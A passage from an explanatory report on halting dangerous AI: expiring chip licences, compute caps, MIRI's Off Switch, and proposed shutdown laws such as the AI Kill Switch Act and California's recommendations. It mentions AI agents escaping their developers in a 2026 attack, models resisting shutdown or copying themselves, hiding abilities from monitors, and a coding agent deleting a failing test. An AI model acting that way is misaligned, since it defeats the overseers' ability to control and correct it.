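5. At zero it halts and looks for another licence. If it finds none, it refuses to compute until its owner supplies one.

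Petrie's sample licence lets a chip run for 10¹⁵ clock cycles, the ticks that pace its work. At two billion cycles a second, the licence would run out in just under six days.

The regulator withholds permission instead of sending a command to stop, because the chip's owner controls what information reaches it and could block the command. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) therefore calls this the only reliable kind of remote off switch. It works even on a chip in an unknown location with no internet connection.

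A chip could slow down instead of stopping when its license expires. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a scheme from RAND in which an unlicensed chip runs at 1% of its normal performance. Ten thousand chips at that level do as much work as a hundred at full speed. That is far too little to train a leading model but may be enough to run an existing one, so a regulator worried about a system already in use would need the chips to stop completely.

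### How long a refused cluster keeps running

For a licence that limits the amount of computation,

*running time = licensed operations ÷ (chips × operations per second × share of capacity in use)*

Suppose a cluster has 10,000 chips, each able to perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and uses 40% of that capacity, or 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. A licence for 10²⁴ operations then lasts 250,000 seconds, or about 2.9 days. If the owner loads a new licence just before the regulator decides to refuse the next one, the cluster can keep running for the full 2.9 days after the refusal, which is the maximum at this rate.

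A licence of this size would last 2.9 days, so it could have covered nearly all of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which lasted about three days. To stop the cluster within an hour, the regulator would have to issue licences for no more than 1.4 × 10²² operations.

A limit on computation doesn't set a fixed deadline. If the owner ran the cluster at 10% of capacity, the same licence would last 11.6 days, though the cluster would do no more work in total. A computation limit suits a regulator who wants to limit training. A time limit is better for stopping an agent, because an agent can do harm without much computation. A chip could enforce both limits and halt at whichever came first.

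The calculation also assumes that the owner has no spare licences. With ten in reserve, the cluster could run for another 29 days. Petrie suggests that regulators ask for proof from the chip that it has used its old licences before they issue more. His later hardware design makes hoarding harder, because each licence is tied to a random number the chip generated, and the allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power. The regulator would still have to limit how often it signs licences, since each new one adds to the allowance.

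### A remote governor for large clusters

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes licences as part of a plan to prevent superintelligence. Aguirre is affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. Under his plan, the US government would give chip makers about a year to meet new requirements. Any high-speed cluster capable of 10¹⁸ operations a second (very roughly a thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips or a hundred of its newer B200s) would then need regular permission from a remote "governor", who would receive data on its use and requests for more computation. The cluster in the example has ten times that capacity.

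By default the governor would be the company that sold the chips, though Aguirre also suggests requiring signatures from several governors. Petrie would rather not leave the decision to manufacturers, because they might approve a customer to avoid bad publicity.

Aguirre would also cap the total computation behind any model's output at 10²⁷ operations and the model's running speed at 10²⁰ operations a second. The second cap limits how fast an AI can act as well as how capable it is. An international agency would later oversee both caps and could lower them.

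*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, proposes a security module on every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would stop the chip from running unless it had up-to-date firmware and, where the rules required one, a current licence. If someone found a flaw in the licensing software, owners would have to install the fix to keep their chips running. The proposal starts from export control and treats international AI agreements as a later use.

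### Knowing when to refuse

The chips stop when their allowance runs out, without anyone having to act. This happens even if the regulator's staff are absent or can't agree, so delay favours safety. At OpenAI in June 2026, by contrast, staff misjudged an alert and left the evaluation running.

The regulator still has to know when to refuse a renewal. The cluster in the example would need about 126 renewals a year, and Petrie expects owners to automate most of the reporting and licence entry. If the regulator's computer also renews every licence unless someone objects, the system runs by default again.

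A regulator could prevent this by requiring a recent test or a current safety case for each renewal. The chips would then stop if a required test had not been done, but they would keep running if the test missed a dangerous ability. Shortening the licence would not speed up testing. If tests are three months apart and a decision takes a month, replacing a three-day licence with a one-hour licence shortens a delay of about four months by less than three days.

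The regulator can stop the chips sooner by refusing renewal first and deliberating while they are idle. But a simple licence counts operations without identifying their purpose, so a refusal also stops any harmless work on the same chips, and it doesn't stop a copy of the model running on someone else's chips.

### Computation as a stand-in for ability

Regulators can count operations far more easily than they can measure ability. A training run of 10²⁷ operations would need a thousand licences like the one in the example, so the regulator would have a thousand chances to stop the run. Anthropic's first policy called for far fewer checks, one at every fourfold rise in effective compute and one every three months.

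Aguirre calls total computation a "very imperfect" proxy for capability and risk. AlphaFold far outperforms people at predicting the shapes of proteins, yet it used about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. He suggests stricter scrutiny for some narrow systems, such as one with expertise in virology, which a cap on computation would miss.

The link between computation and ability also changes as training methods improve. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, cites a 2024 estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. Aguirre cites a similar factor of 2.5 for image recognition.

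These estimates may already be too low, because faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the recent speed-up that METR measured at Anthropic. If algorithms now improved twice as fast, the yearly factor would be nine. A regulator who wanted a cap to keep holding ability at the same level would have to lower it as follows:

| Years after the cap begins | Threefold progress a year | Ninefold progress a year |
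|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁷ | 10²⁷ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁶ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁵ | 1.4 × 10²⁴ |

A regulator can at least plan for a steady decline in the computation needed for a given capability, but Scher and colleagues point out that a single invention can match years of ordinary progress. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by an estimated factor of 7.2, or about two years of progress. A regulator counting operations would not have detected this improvement.

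Some capability gains need no extra computation. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored higher on ARC-AGI-3 with a different harness. A licence can limit gains that come from scale but offers almost no protection against gains like this one.

### The Off Switch and the Halt

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) of MIRI's technical governance team propose an Off Switch, which they define as the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure that a legitimate authority would need to halt all dangerous AI development and use worldwide. They call the moratorium itself a Halt. They believe a Halt will be necessary, but their main request is that governments build the Off Switch in advance so that a Halt is possible.

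A Halt might begin with an emergency, such as an AI escaping its developers, and the first task would be to limit the harm. A pause of months or years would follow, perhaps starting in the United States alone, while governments negotiated and set up monitoring. The long-term moratorium could last decades, ending only when people had justified confidence that further development would not cause a catastrophe.

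Chip licences would be one component of this system. Barnett and Scher leave open who should control the Off Switch, which abilities should trigger it and how many false alarms are tolerable. They think deciding when to use it is especially difficult because the decision depends on forecasts, and they expect that deciding too late would be fatal.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues largely avoids that choice by setting a low limit. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The licence in the example also allows 10²⁴ operations, so that cluster could reach the upper threshold in 2.9 days and the lower one in 42 minutes. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about four times the permitted maximum to train.

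The agreement also prohibits anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside a monitored facility. At the speed assumed in the example, 16 chips would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations. But if algorithms improve threefold a year, a single chip could do the work of those 16 after two and a half years, or after 15 months if they improve ninefold a year. Scher and colleagues conclude that the agreement must also restrict research into better algorithms, or ordinary computers would eventually become dangerous. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

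The thresholds are low because nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous ability will appear. Once someone has trained a dangerous system, governments must also control where it runs, which is much more intrusive. Stopping early means the world gives up the benefits of models that might have been safe.

An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement and could change the thresholds. A pause by the United States alone might last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither government is willing to sign such an agreement now.

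### Hardware and law in late 2026

Parts of the technology are already in commercial use. Owners can lock a stolen iPhone remotely, and Intel has sold processors with features that customers pay to unlock. CNAS found that leading chip makers already included many of the necessary security features, and Nvidia's documentation suggests that the H100 has those that Petrie's firmware design needs most. Petrie estimated that engineers could build a proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six.

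Hardened hardware takes longer to develop. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still treated hardware off-switches as proposals and called development time a central unresolved constraint. It rated a simpler control, suspending a customer's cloud account, as ready to use. Suspension depends on the cloud company's cooperation and can't stop a developer that owns its chips.

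American lawmakers have focused on locating chips. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department set up ways to verify where advanced AI chips are and make manufacturers report suspected diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that the bill did not require companies to build in location tracking or remote shutdown, and that it accepted some existing business practices as security mechanisms.

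Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach the act to the annual defence bill with minimal changes. Congress still had to pass that bill. Even if it does, the act will not create a licence that expires. One of its supporters, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, recommends location verification partly because it needs no "kill switches, backdoors, or hardware changes".

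Verifying location would still help a later licensing scheme, because inspectors need to know where chips are before they can check them for tampering.

### Old chips and tampering

Chips already in use are the largest gap. New designs take years to reach the market and longer to displace old ones. A firmware update could cover many existing chips sooner, but Scher and colleagues note that owners could refuse to install it. Petrie suggests making the update a condition of warranties and future purchases. This would work on companies that plan to buy more chips from the same supplier, but probably not on smugglers.

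Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total. They are responding to the objection that new chips will soon make up most of the world's computing power. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers diverted 140,000 advanced chips to China in 2024. At the speed and utilization assumed in the example, that many chips would reach Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷ operations in about seven months if somebody could connect them.

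CNAS warns that manufacturers generally don't design commercial security features to withstand a well-funded attacker who has physical possession of the chip. To resist such an attacker, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes putting thousands of small security blocks on each chip. Every block checks for permission independently and controls some essential operation, such as routing data. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the operations they control.

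Ten thousand such blocks would occupy about 0.5% of a chip the size of an H100. That is a small area to give up if the defence works, and the defence doesn't rely on a single barrier. Petrie mainly aims to stop a secret project with about a billion dollars from unlocking 10,000 or more chips. A government that helps to design or manufacture the chips would be harder to stop, so he recommends auditing the designs and taking apart a sample of finished chips to guard against that.

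### Keys and outages

Anyone who stole the regulator's private key could issue unlimited licences. Petrie and Aguirre both suggest requiring signatures from several bodies. The number required determines how easily a thief can defeat the system, and also who can halt the chips. With five governors, the possibilities include:

| Signatures needed | Keys a thief must steal | Refusals needed to halt the chips |
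|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* mentions an arrangement in which a chip can keep running with a licence from any one of several governments. This protects the chip's owner from a single hostile government, but one careless government could keep a dangerous system running. If every government's licence were required, any one of them could stop everyone's chips. Requiring licences from three of five governments is a reasonable compromise, though three governments would then have to agree on a renewal every few days.

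Losing the keys would be as serious as having them stolen, because no one could ever renew a licence. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places. He would also use different keys for different batches of chips, so that one theft would not unlock them all.

A broken connection between the chips and the regulator could cause a false halt. Petrie proposes licences that last for days, which would leave time to restore the connection or to send licences by satellite or on a physical storage device. If the owner in the example renews when half the allowance remains, the cluster can keep running through an outage of about 35 hours. But a longer licence also lets a cluster run for longer after the regulator refuses to renew it. A one-hour licence would stop a dangerous system quickly, but any outage longer than an hour would also stop every harmless system.

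### Power over everyone's computing

Whoever signs the licences decides whether each chip in the scheme can restart, and could use that power against a business rival, a political opponent or another country. Aguirre concedes that his plan resembles the nationalisation of computing power. In response to concerns about surveillance, CNAS says licences need no secret monitoring or back doors, and Aguirre would limit oversight to usage data, without access to the models.

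*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, warns that even the Chip Security Act could erode trust in American technology if lawmakers design it badly. A licence controlled from Washington would give foreign buyers more reason to worry, since it could switch off chips they had paid for. They might turn to suppliers outside the scheme, and the licences would then cover fewer of the world's chips.

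Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the agreement they propose. They call for shared control, narrow powers and transparency, and argue that the present course is worse because a superintelligence built by a private company might leave between one and ten people in control of it. That comparison will persuade only people who expect superintelligence fairly soon. Anyone who doubts that timing will compare the agreement with ordinary regulation, and will want much stronger evidence of danger before giving a few governments the power to shut off the world's most powerful computers.

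## Laws on emergency shutdown

Chip licences would require a regulator to keep renewing permission. Most lawmakers have tried the simpler approach of making developers build a stop control and deciding who may order its use. The European Union put a stop requirement into its AI Act in 2024, and two members of the House of Representatives, a senator and the governor of California all promoted versions of this approach in the second half of 2026.

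None of these measures would halt a system just because it had gained an unapproved capability. Some apply only when there is harm, misconduct or imminent danger, and others leave the decision to whoever runs the system.

The American proposals were preceded by SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. It would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down fully and promptly, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. OpenAI, Meta, Google and Hugging Face criticised the bill, and *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'* (Jackson, 2025) reports complaints about "technically infeasible requirements". That objection remains reasonable for models that anyone can download, but it is now harder to defend for models that a company runs on its own computers, since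 OpenAI says Control Room can cut off a research job within 35 seconds.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the U.S. House on 23 July 2026. The bill would require developers to keep the ability to stop a model's output, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down.

The duty covers an AI system whose development used more than $100 million of computing power at market prices. It applies only if the company running the system offers the system to outsiders and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A new model has no revenue from the previous year, so a company could argue that the duty doesn't apply until the model's second year. The Department of Homeland Security could close that gap when it updates the definitions, which the bill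 requires it to do within 90 days and then annually.

These limits exempt small firms, but they might also have excluded the main model in the July attack on Hugging Face, because it was an unreleased research model with no outside customers or revenue. The bill also excludes anything that happens during red-teaming (deliberate attempts to find a system's flaws) or other structured testing, and the attack grew out of a test. The government could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents escaped, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment.

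Lieu's draft is dated 13 July, the day the attack ended and three days before Hugging Face disclosed it, so the sponsors can't have had the attack in mind when they wrote these clauses. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports that they later cited the attack in support of the bill.

The secretary of homeland security could order a halt only after determining that one of these incidents had occurred:

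- the system interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- its unintended conduct killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million of damage
- it concealed an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- it pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by changing its own safety restrictions without permission

Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a wider power than the bill's text grants, to slow or shut down a system "that can cause catastrophic harm". Under the text, the ability to cause harm isn't enough for an order. If a test showed that a model could design a new pathogen, and the model had neither misbehaved nor hidden the ability, the secretary would have no grounds to act. The department must consider requiring companies to have graded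 measures ready for when there is evidence of a credible risk, but the secretary can order their use only after an incident.

The unintended-goal trigger is much looser, because it requires no damage. A coding agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the program is arguably pursuing a goal nobody intended. Without the rule that an order must be proportionate, officials could use this trigger to halt almost any system.

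Under the proposed US AI Kill Switch Act, the company would carry out an emergency shutdown order itself. It would also have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, tell users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* notes that the government would get no direct access to developers' servers. Federal officials would verify the halt after the order through audits, operating data or inspections. The bill doesn't require anyone to rehearse a shutdown beforehand, and the shutdown standards the department must publish would be voluntary.

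A company that ignores an order could be fined up to $20 million a day. This is about 15 times the daily revenue from the model for a company that only just meets the revenue test, but only about 15% of a day's revenue for one that earns $50 billion a year. The larger company might prefer to pay. The department can also refer the case to the attorney general, who can go to court, and a large company would probably worry about that more than the fine.

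The bill has no separate clause on restarting. A company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the secretary has five days to answer. If the secretary doesn't answer, the request counts as refused. The company can also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. Asking the secretary to reconsider doesn't suspend the order, so delay keeps the system off, as it does when a chip licence expires. But the bill sets no test for lifting an order, so the secretary could allow a restart before anyone had found the cause.

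### A button that companies keep

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed a lighter requirement in his AI Emergency Button Act. Anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States would have to include a kill switch, and the seller would decide when to use it. Kennedy spoke of AI systems becoming uncontrollable and described recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, as the worst case, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

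A law that leaves the shutdown switch with the company would presumably also let the company decide when to restart. OpenAI could already stop its own evaluations before the July attack, and a legal duty to have a shutdown switch would not have corrected its staff's misjudgements.

Kennedy asked the Senate on 16 September to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked it. He objected that such a broad mandate could reach search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into "drug prescription analysis". He proposed a committee to study superintelligence instead, which Kennedy rejected as further delay. Paul's objection is fair against an open-ended duty but much weaker against the Kill Switch Act, which has cost and revenue limits.

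### California's order and its recommendations

Newsom signed an executive order on 18 September 2026, two years after his veto. It directed state agencies to report by 16 November on whether a kill switch was feasible (The Korea Times, *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'*, 2026), but did not impose one. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) named four outside advisers, including Gillian Hadfield, who studies AI law and alignment, and Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official.

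Their report recommends giving the state the power to order an immediate halt. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes the trigger as compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk of losing human control. The state could act before anyone has died or the system has done anything. Of the shutdown powers, this is the closest to a capability trigger because a capability test could supply part of the evidence, although the result would still have to show that disaster was near.

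Under the California proposal described in Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, developers would act first, and state officials would step in only in exceptional cases, when a company could not or would not contain a serious danger. Companies would prepare shutdown procedures with their cloud providers, covering training runs and autonomous agents as well as public access. Independent bodies would regularly test these procedures, including whether a model could resist shutdown or copy parts of itself elsewhere. Such testing is a clear improvement on the Kill Switch Act, under which a shutdown might not be fully tested until a real emergency.

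Those testers need to be independent of the companies they check. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* quotes Rif Saurous of METR telling a state hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories. The report suggests that the state license auditors and consider assigning them to companies.

An order would take effect at once, though the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and to withdraw the order once the imminent danger had passed. The state's Office of Emergency Services would investigate afterwards.

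The rule for withdrawing a shutdown order needs tighter wording. The danger may have passed only because the model was switched off, and an official who overlooked this could lift the order before anyone had fixed the problem. A safer rule would require the official to assess whether the danger would return if the model ran again.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European requirement, Article 14 of the EU AI Act, is older and more limited. It covers high-risk systems, which are classified mainly by their use, such as hiring or running critical infrastructure. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them while they are in use. Where appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

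Article 14 sets no trigger for a halt and gives no official the power to order one. The person overseeing the system decides when to halt it. The article doesn't specify who may restart a halted system, so in practice the organisation using it usually will. Before selling the system, its provider has to show that it meets the requirements, in many cases through the provider's own assessment.

A legal shutdown requirement that applies only to high-risk uses suits a hiring tool that starts rejecting every applicant from one town. It does little about a general-purpose model that gains a dangerous skill during training, because nobody has yet put that model to a high-risk use.

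| | AI Kill Switch Act | California's recommendations | Article 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Builds the control** | Large commercial developers | Large developers, with cloud providers | Provider of a high-risk system |
| **Trigger** | An incident that has occurred | Imminent catastrophe or serious risk of lost control | Overseer's judgement |
| **Orders the halt** | Homeland security secretary | The company first, then the state | Person overseeing the system |
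| **Verifies** | Federal officials, after an order | Independent testers, regularly | Provider or an outside assessor, before sale |
| **Lifts the halt** | The secretary or a court, with no stated test | The state, when danger has passed, or a court | Not specified |

As of early December 2026, none of the American proposals was law. The Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917 in the U.S. House) and Kennedy's bill will both lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes them first. California's recommendations need legislation, which lawmakers could propose from 7 December, when they returned. According to Al Bayan, Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he intends to work with them on it. Article 14 is law, but the EU's Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.

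### What an incident trigger does to response time

A capability trigger permits action once a test can detect a gain. An incident trigger permits it only after the system has used the gain, when some of the time available to stop it has already passed. One of the Kill Switch Act's triggers is interference with a shutdown instruction. Failed interference gives officials a useful warning, but if the interference succeeds, the system has reached the unstoppable level and the order comes too late.

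Reporting adds to the delay. The Kill Switch Act gives a company 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. California's report would cut the state's own limit from 15 days to 48 hours, or 24 hours for an imminent catastrophic risk. Applying each deadline to the July attack, which began on 11 July and which OpenAI traced to its own agents on 20 July, gives:

| Reporting deadline | Latest date the government hears | Days since the attack began |
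|---|---|---|
| 15 days | 4 August | 24 |
| 48 hours | 22 July | 11 |
| 24 hours | 21 July | 10 |

The shorter deadlines save about two weeks, but they don't shorten the nine days OpenAI took to recognise its own agents. After a report arrives, officials would still have to consult, decide and issue an order. Suppose a system is one doubling of ability away from being unstoppable when the attack begins. Even the 24-day delay leaves time to act if ability doubles every four months, but all three reports arrive too late if it doubles every week.

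One proposed California ballot initiative would instead have required large AI companies to notify a new state commission before expanding a system's capabilities. The official summary is the Attorney General of California's *Regulates Certain Large Artificial Intelligence (AI) Companies*, dated 4 February 2026. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *All Initiatives* explains that the commission could have delayed an expansion in limited circumstances. This is the only one of these proposals that uses a capability gain as its trigger. It would have covered gains the developer planned, such as a new model or new tools, but not unexpected abilities, because a developer can't give notice of those. Development would also presumably have continued unless the commission objected.

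California's November report recommends a power to cap recursive self-improvement, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Developers would also have to disclose how much computing they devote to automated AI research. A cap could slow capability growth, which would give people more time to respond.

Based on METR's rough estimates, Anthropic's models would be improving by about 18 index points a year instead of 29 without the part of the recent speed-up that METR guesses AI caused. At 5 points per doubling, a window of two doublings would lengthen from about four months to nearly seven. That is a larger gain than any of the reporting deadlines offers, but it depends on METR's guess and on companies outside California not continuing as before.

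Senator Bernie Sanders goes much further with a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a cabinet department to enforce the ban (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The ban depends on a system's level of ability rather than on harm, but regulators would have to recognise that a system was approaching that level before anyone built it.

### When nobody has the right to stop a system

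Supporters of these laws argue that a working switch is useless if nobody has clear authority to use it. Oren Perez, a legal scholar, tested a similar idea in a study of AI incidents by asking whether each of 1,213 cases had a "usable stop", which depends on legal as well as practical conditions. About 80% had none, and he concluded that the missing condition was usually legal.

If that is right, engineering alone would not close most of the gap, and in many cases naming an official who may order a halt would help more than building another mechanism. Reported incidents aren't a random sample of AI systems, though, because they include only cases where something has already gone wrong. The finding therefore supports the emergency powers better than it supports any rule about capability gains. It also doesn't fit the July attack well, since OpenAI had the right to stop its own agents but lacked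 the understanding to do it sooner.

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier and Klaassen (2026) also complain that it remains unclear who would use these switches, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. The Kill Switch Act does name an official and list incidents. It is less clear how far an order should reach and what should end it.

### The cost to people who depend on the system

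A halted model stops working for everyone who relies on it, including users who did nothing wrong. TechRepublic describes this as a business continuity problem, and the Kill Switch Act requires the department to consider the risk to critical infrastructure. It also suggests moving services to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. The bill provides no compensation for users or the company.

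A tested backup model lets officials order a halt on weaker evidence, which usually means acting earlier. Suppose, hypothetically, that 10,000 businesses each lose $5,000 a day when a model stops, and the halt lasts 18 days. The total loss is $900 million. If the halt would prevent a $10 billion disaster, it is worth ordering only when the chance of that disaster is above 9%. If an older model can do enough of the work to avoid 80% of the loss, the halt costs $180 million and is worth ordering at any chance above 1.8%.

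The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 lasted roughly eighteen days. Arab48's *مشروع قانون أميركي يقترح "زر قتل" للذكاء الاصطناعي في حالات الطوارئ* (2026) reports Lieu's explanation that the Commerce Department temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models because of their cyber abilities. On his account, the federal government had already halted the use of a model because of what it could do, without waiting for an incident, which is a broader ground for action than his own bill contains. Lieu cited the case while arguing for new powers, but it shows at least that a capability can be a practical reason for a government to intervene.

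The case is less useful for judging how much customers lose in a shutdown. They had had little time to build services around such a new model, and those who went back to Claude Opus 4.8 would have given up only about four months of progress at the usual rate. Hospitals and banks that had used a model for two years would lose more if it were stopped. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) warns that when essential institutions share the same models, their failures may no longer be isolated. A deliberate halt would also affect these institutions together, since they would all lose the model on the same day and look for a replacement at once.

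Regulators have a reason to intervene early in a model's life, because a halt before release takes away nothing that users already have. Each month after release, more people would be harmed by a halt and would press officials not to order one. A law that requires a halt only after serious harm will therefore often require it when it is most disruptive.

### Abuse, attacks and copies

A government that can switch off a model might use the power against a company it dislikes, or decline to use it against one it favours. The Kill Switch Act limits this by requiring the secretary to consult two other officials, report each order to Congress and defend it in court if it is challenged. These are real checks, but the secretary also decides the company's first appeal, and can refuse it by doing nothing. The trigger for unintended goals is vague enough to give a hostile official an excuse to order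 a shutdown. The bill also exempts companies' nonpublic submissions from freedom of information laws, which protects trade secrets but makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether an order was justified.

California's plan requires stronger evidence and lets a developer ask a court for immediate relief. However, a judge might then allow a dangerous system to restart after hearing mainly from the company that built it. Courts could reduce that risk by hearing from the independent testers before lifting an order.

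A criminal or foreign government that took control of a shutdown mechanism could cut off every customer of a large AI company. The Kill Switch Act leaves each company in control of its own mechanism, so an attacker couldn't shut down every company by capturing a single switch. An attacker might still forge an order, so companies would need a way to confirm that an order was genuine without delaying the response much.

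Legal shutdown orders are hardest to enforce against copies of a model. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* notes that capable models can take steps to resist shutdown, including copying themselves. People can also copy a model, and once a developer has published its weights, no order to that developer will stop the copies. According to Al Bayan, California's report says that disabling models already running on independent servers would be difficult, and it treats full shutdown as a last resort.

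Supporters can reply that many dangerous systems will still be running on their developer's computers when the alarm is raised, and that stopping those is worthwhile even if some copies survive. Lieu cited a remark by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark that the industry has an accelerator but no brake. A partial shutdown is better than none, but shutdown works best before a model's weights have left the company, and only a shutdown triggered by the model's abilities could reliably happen that early.
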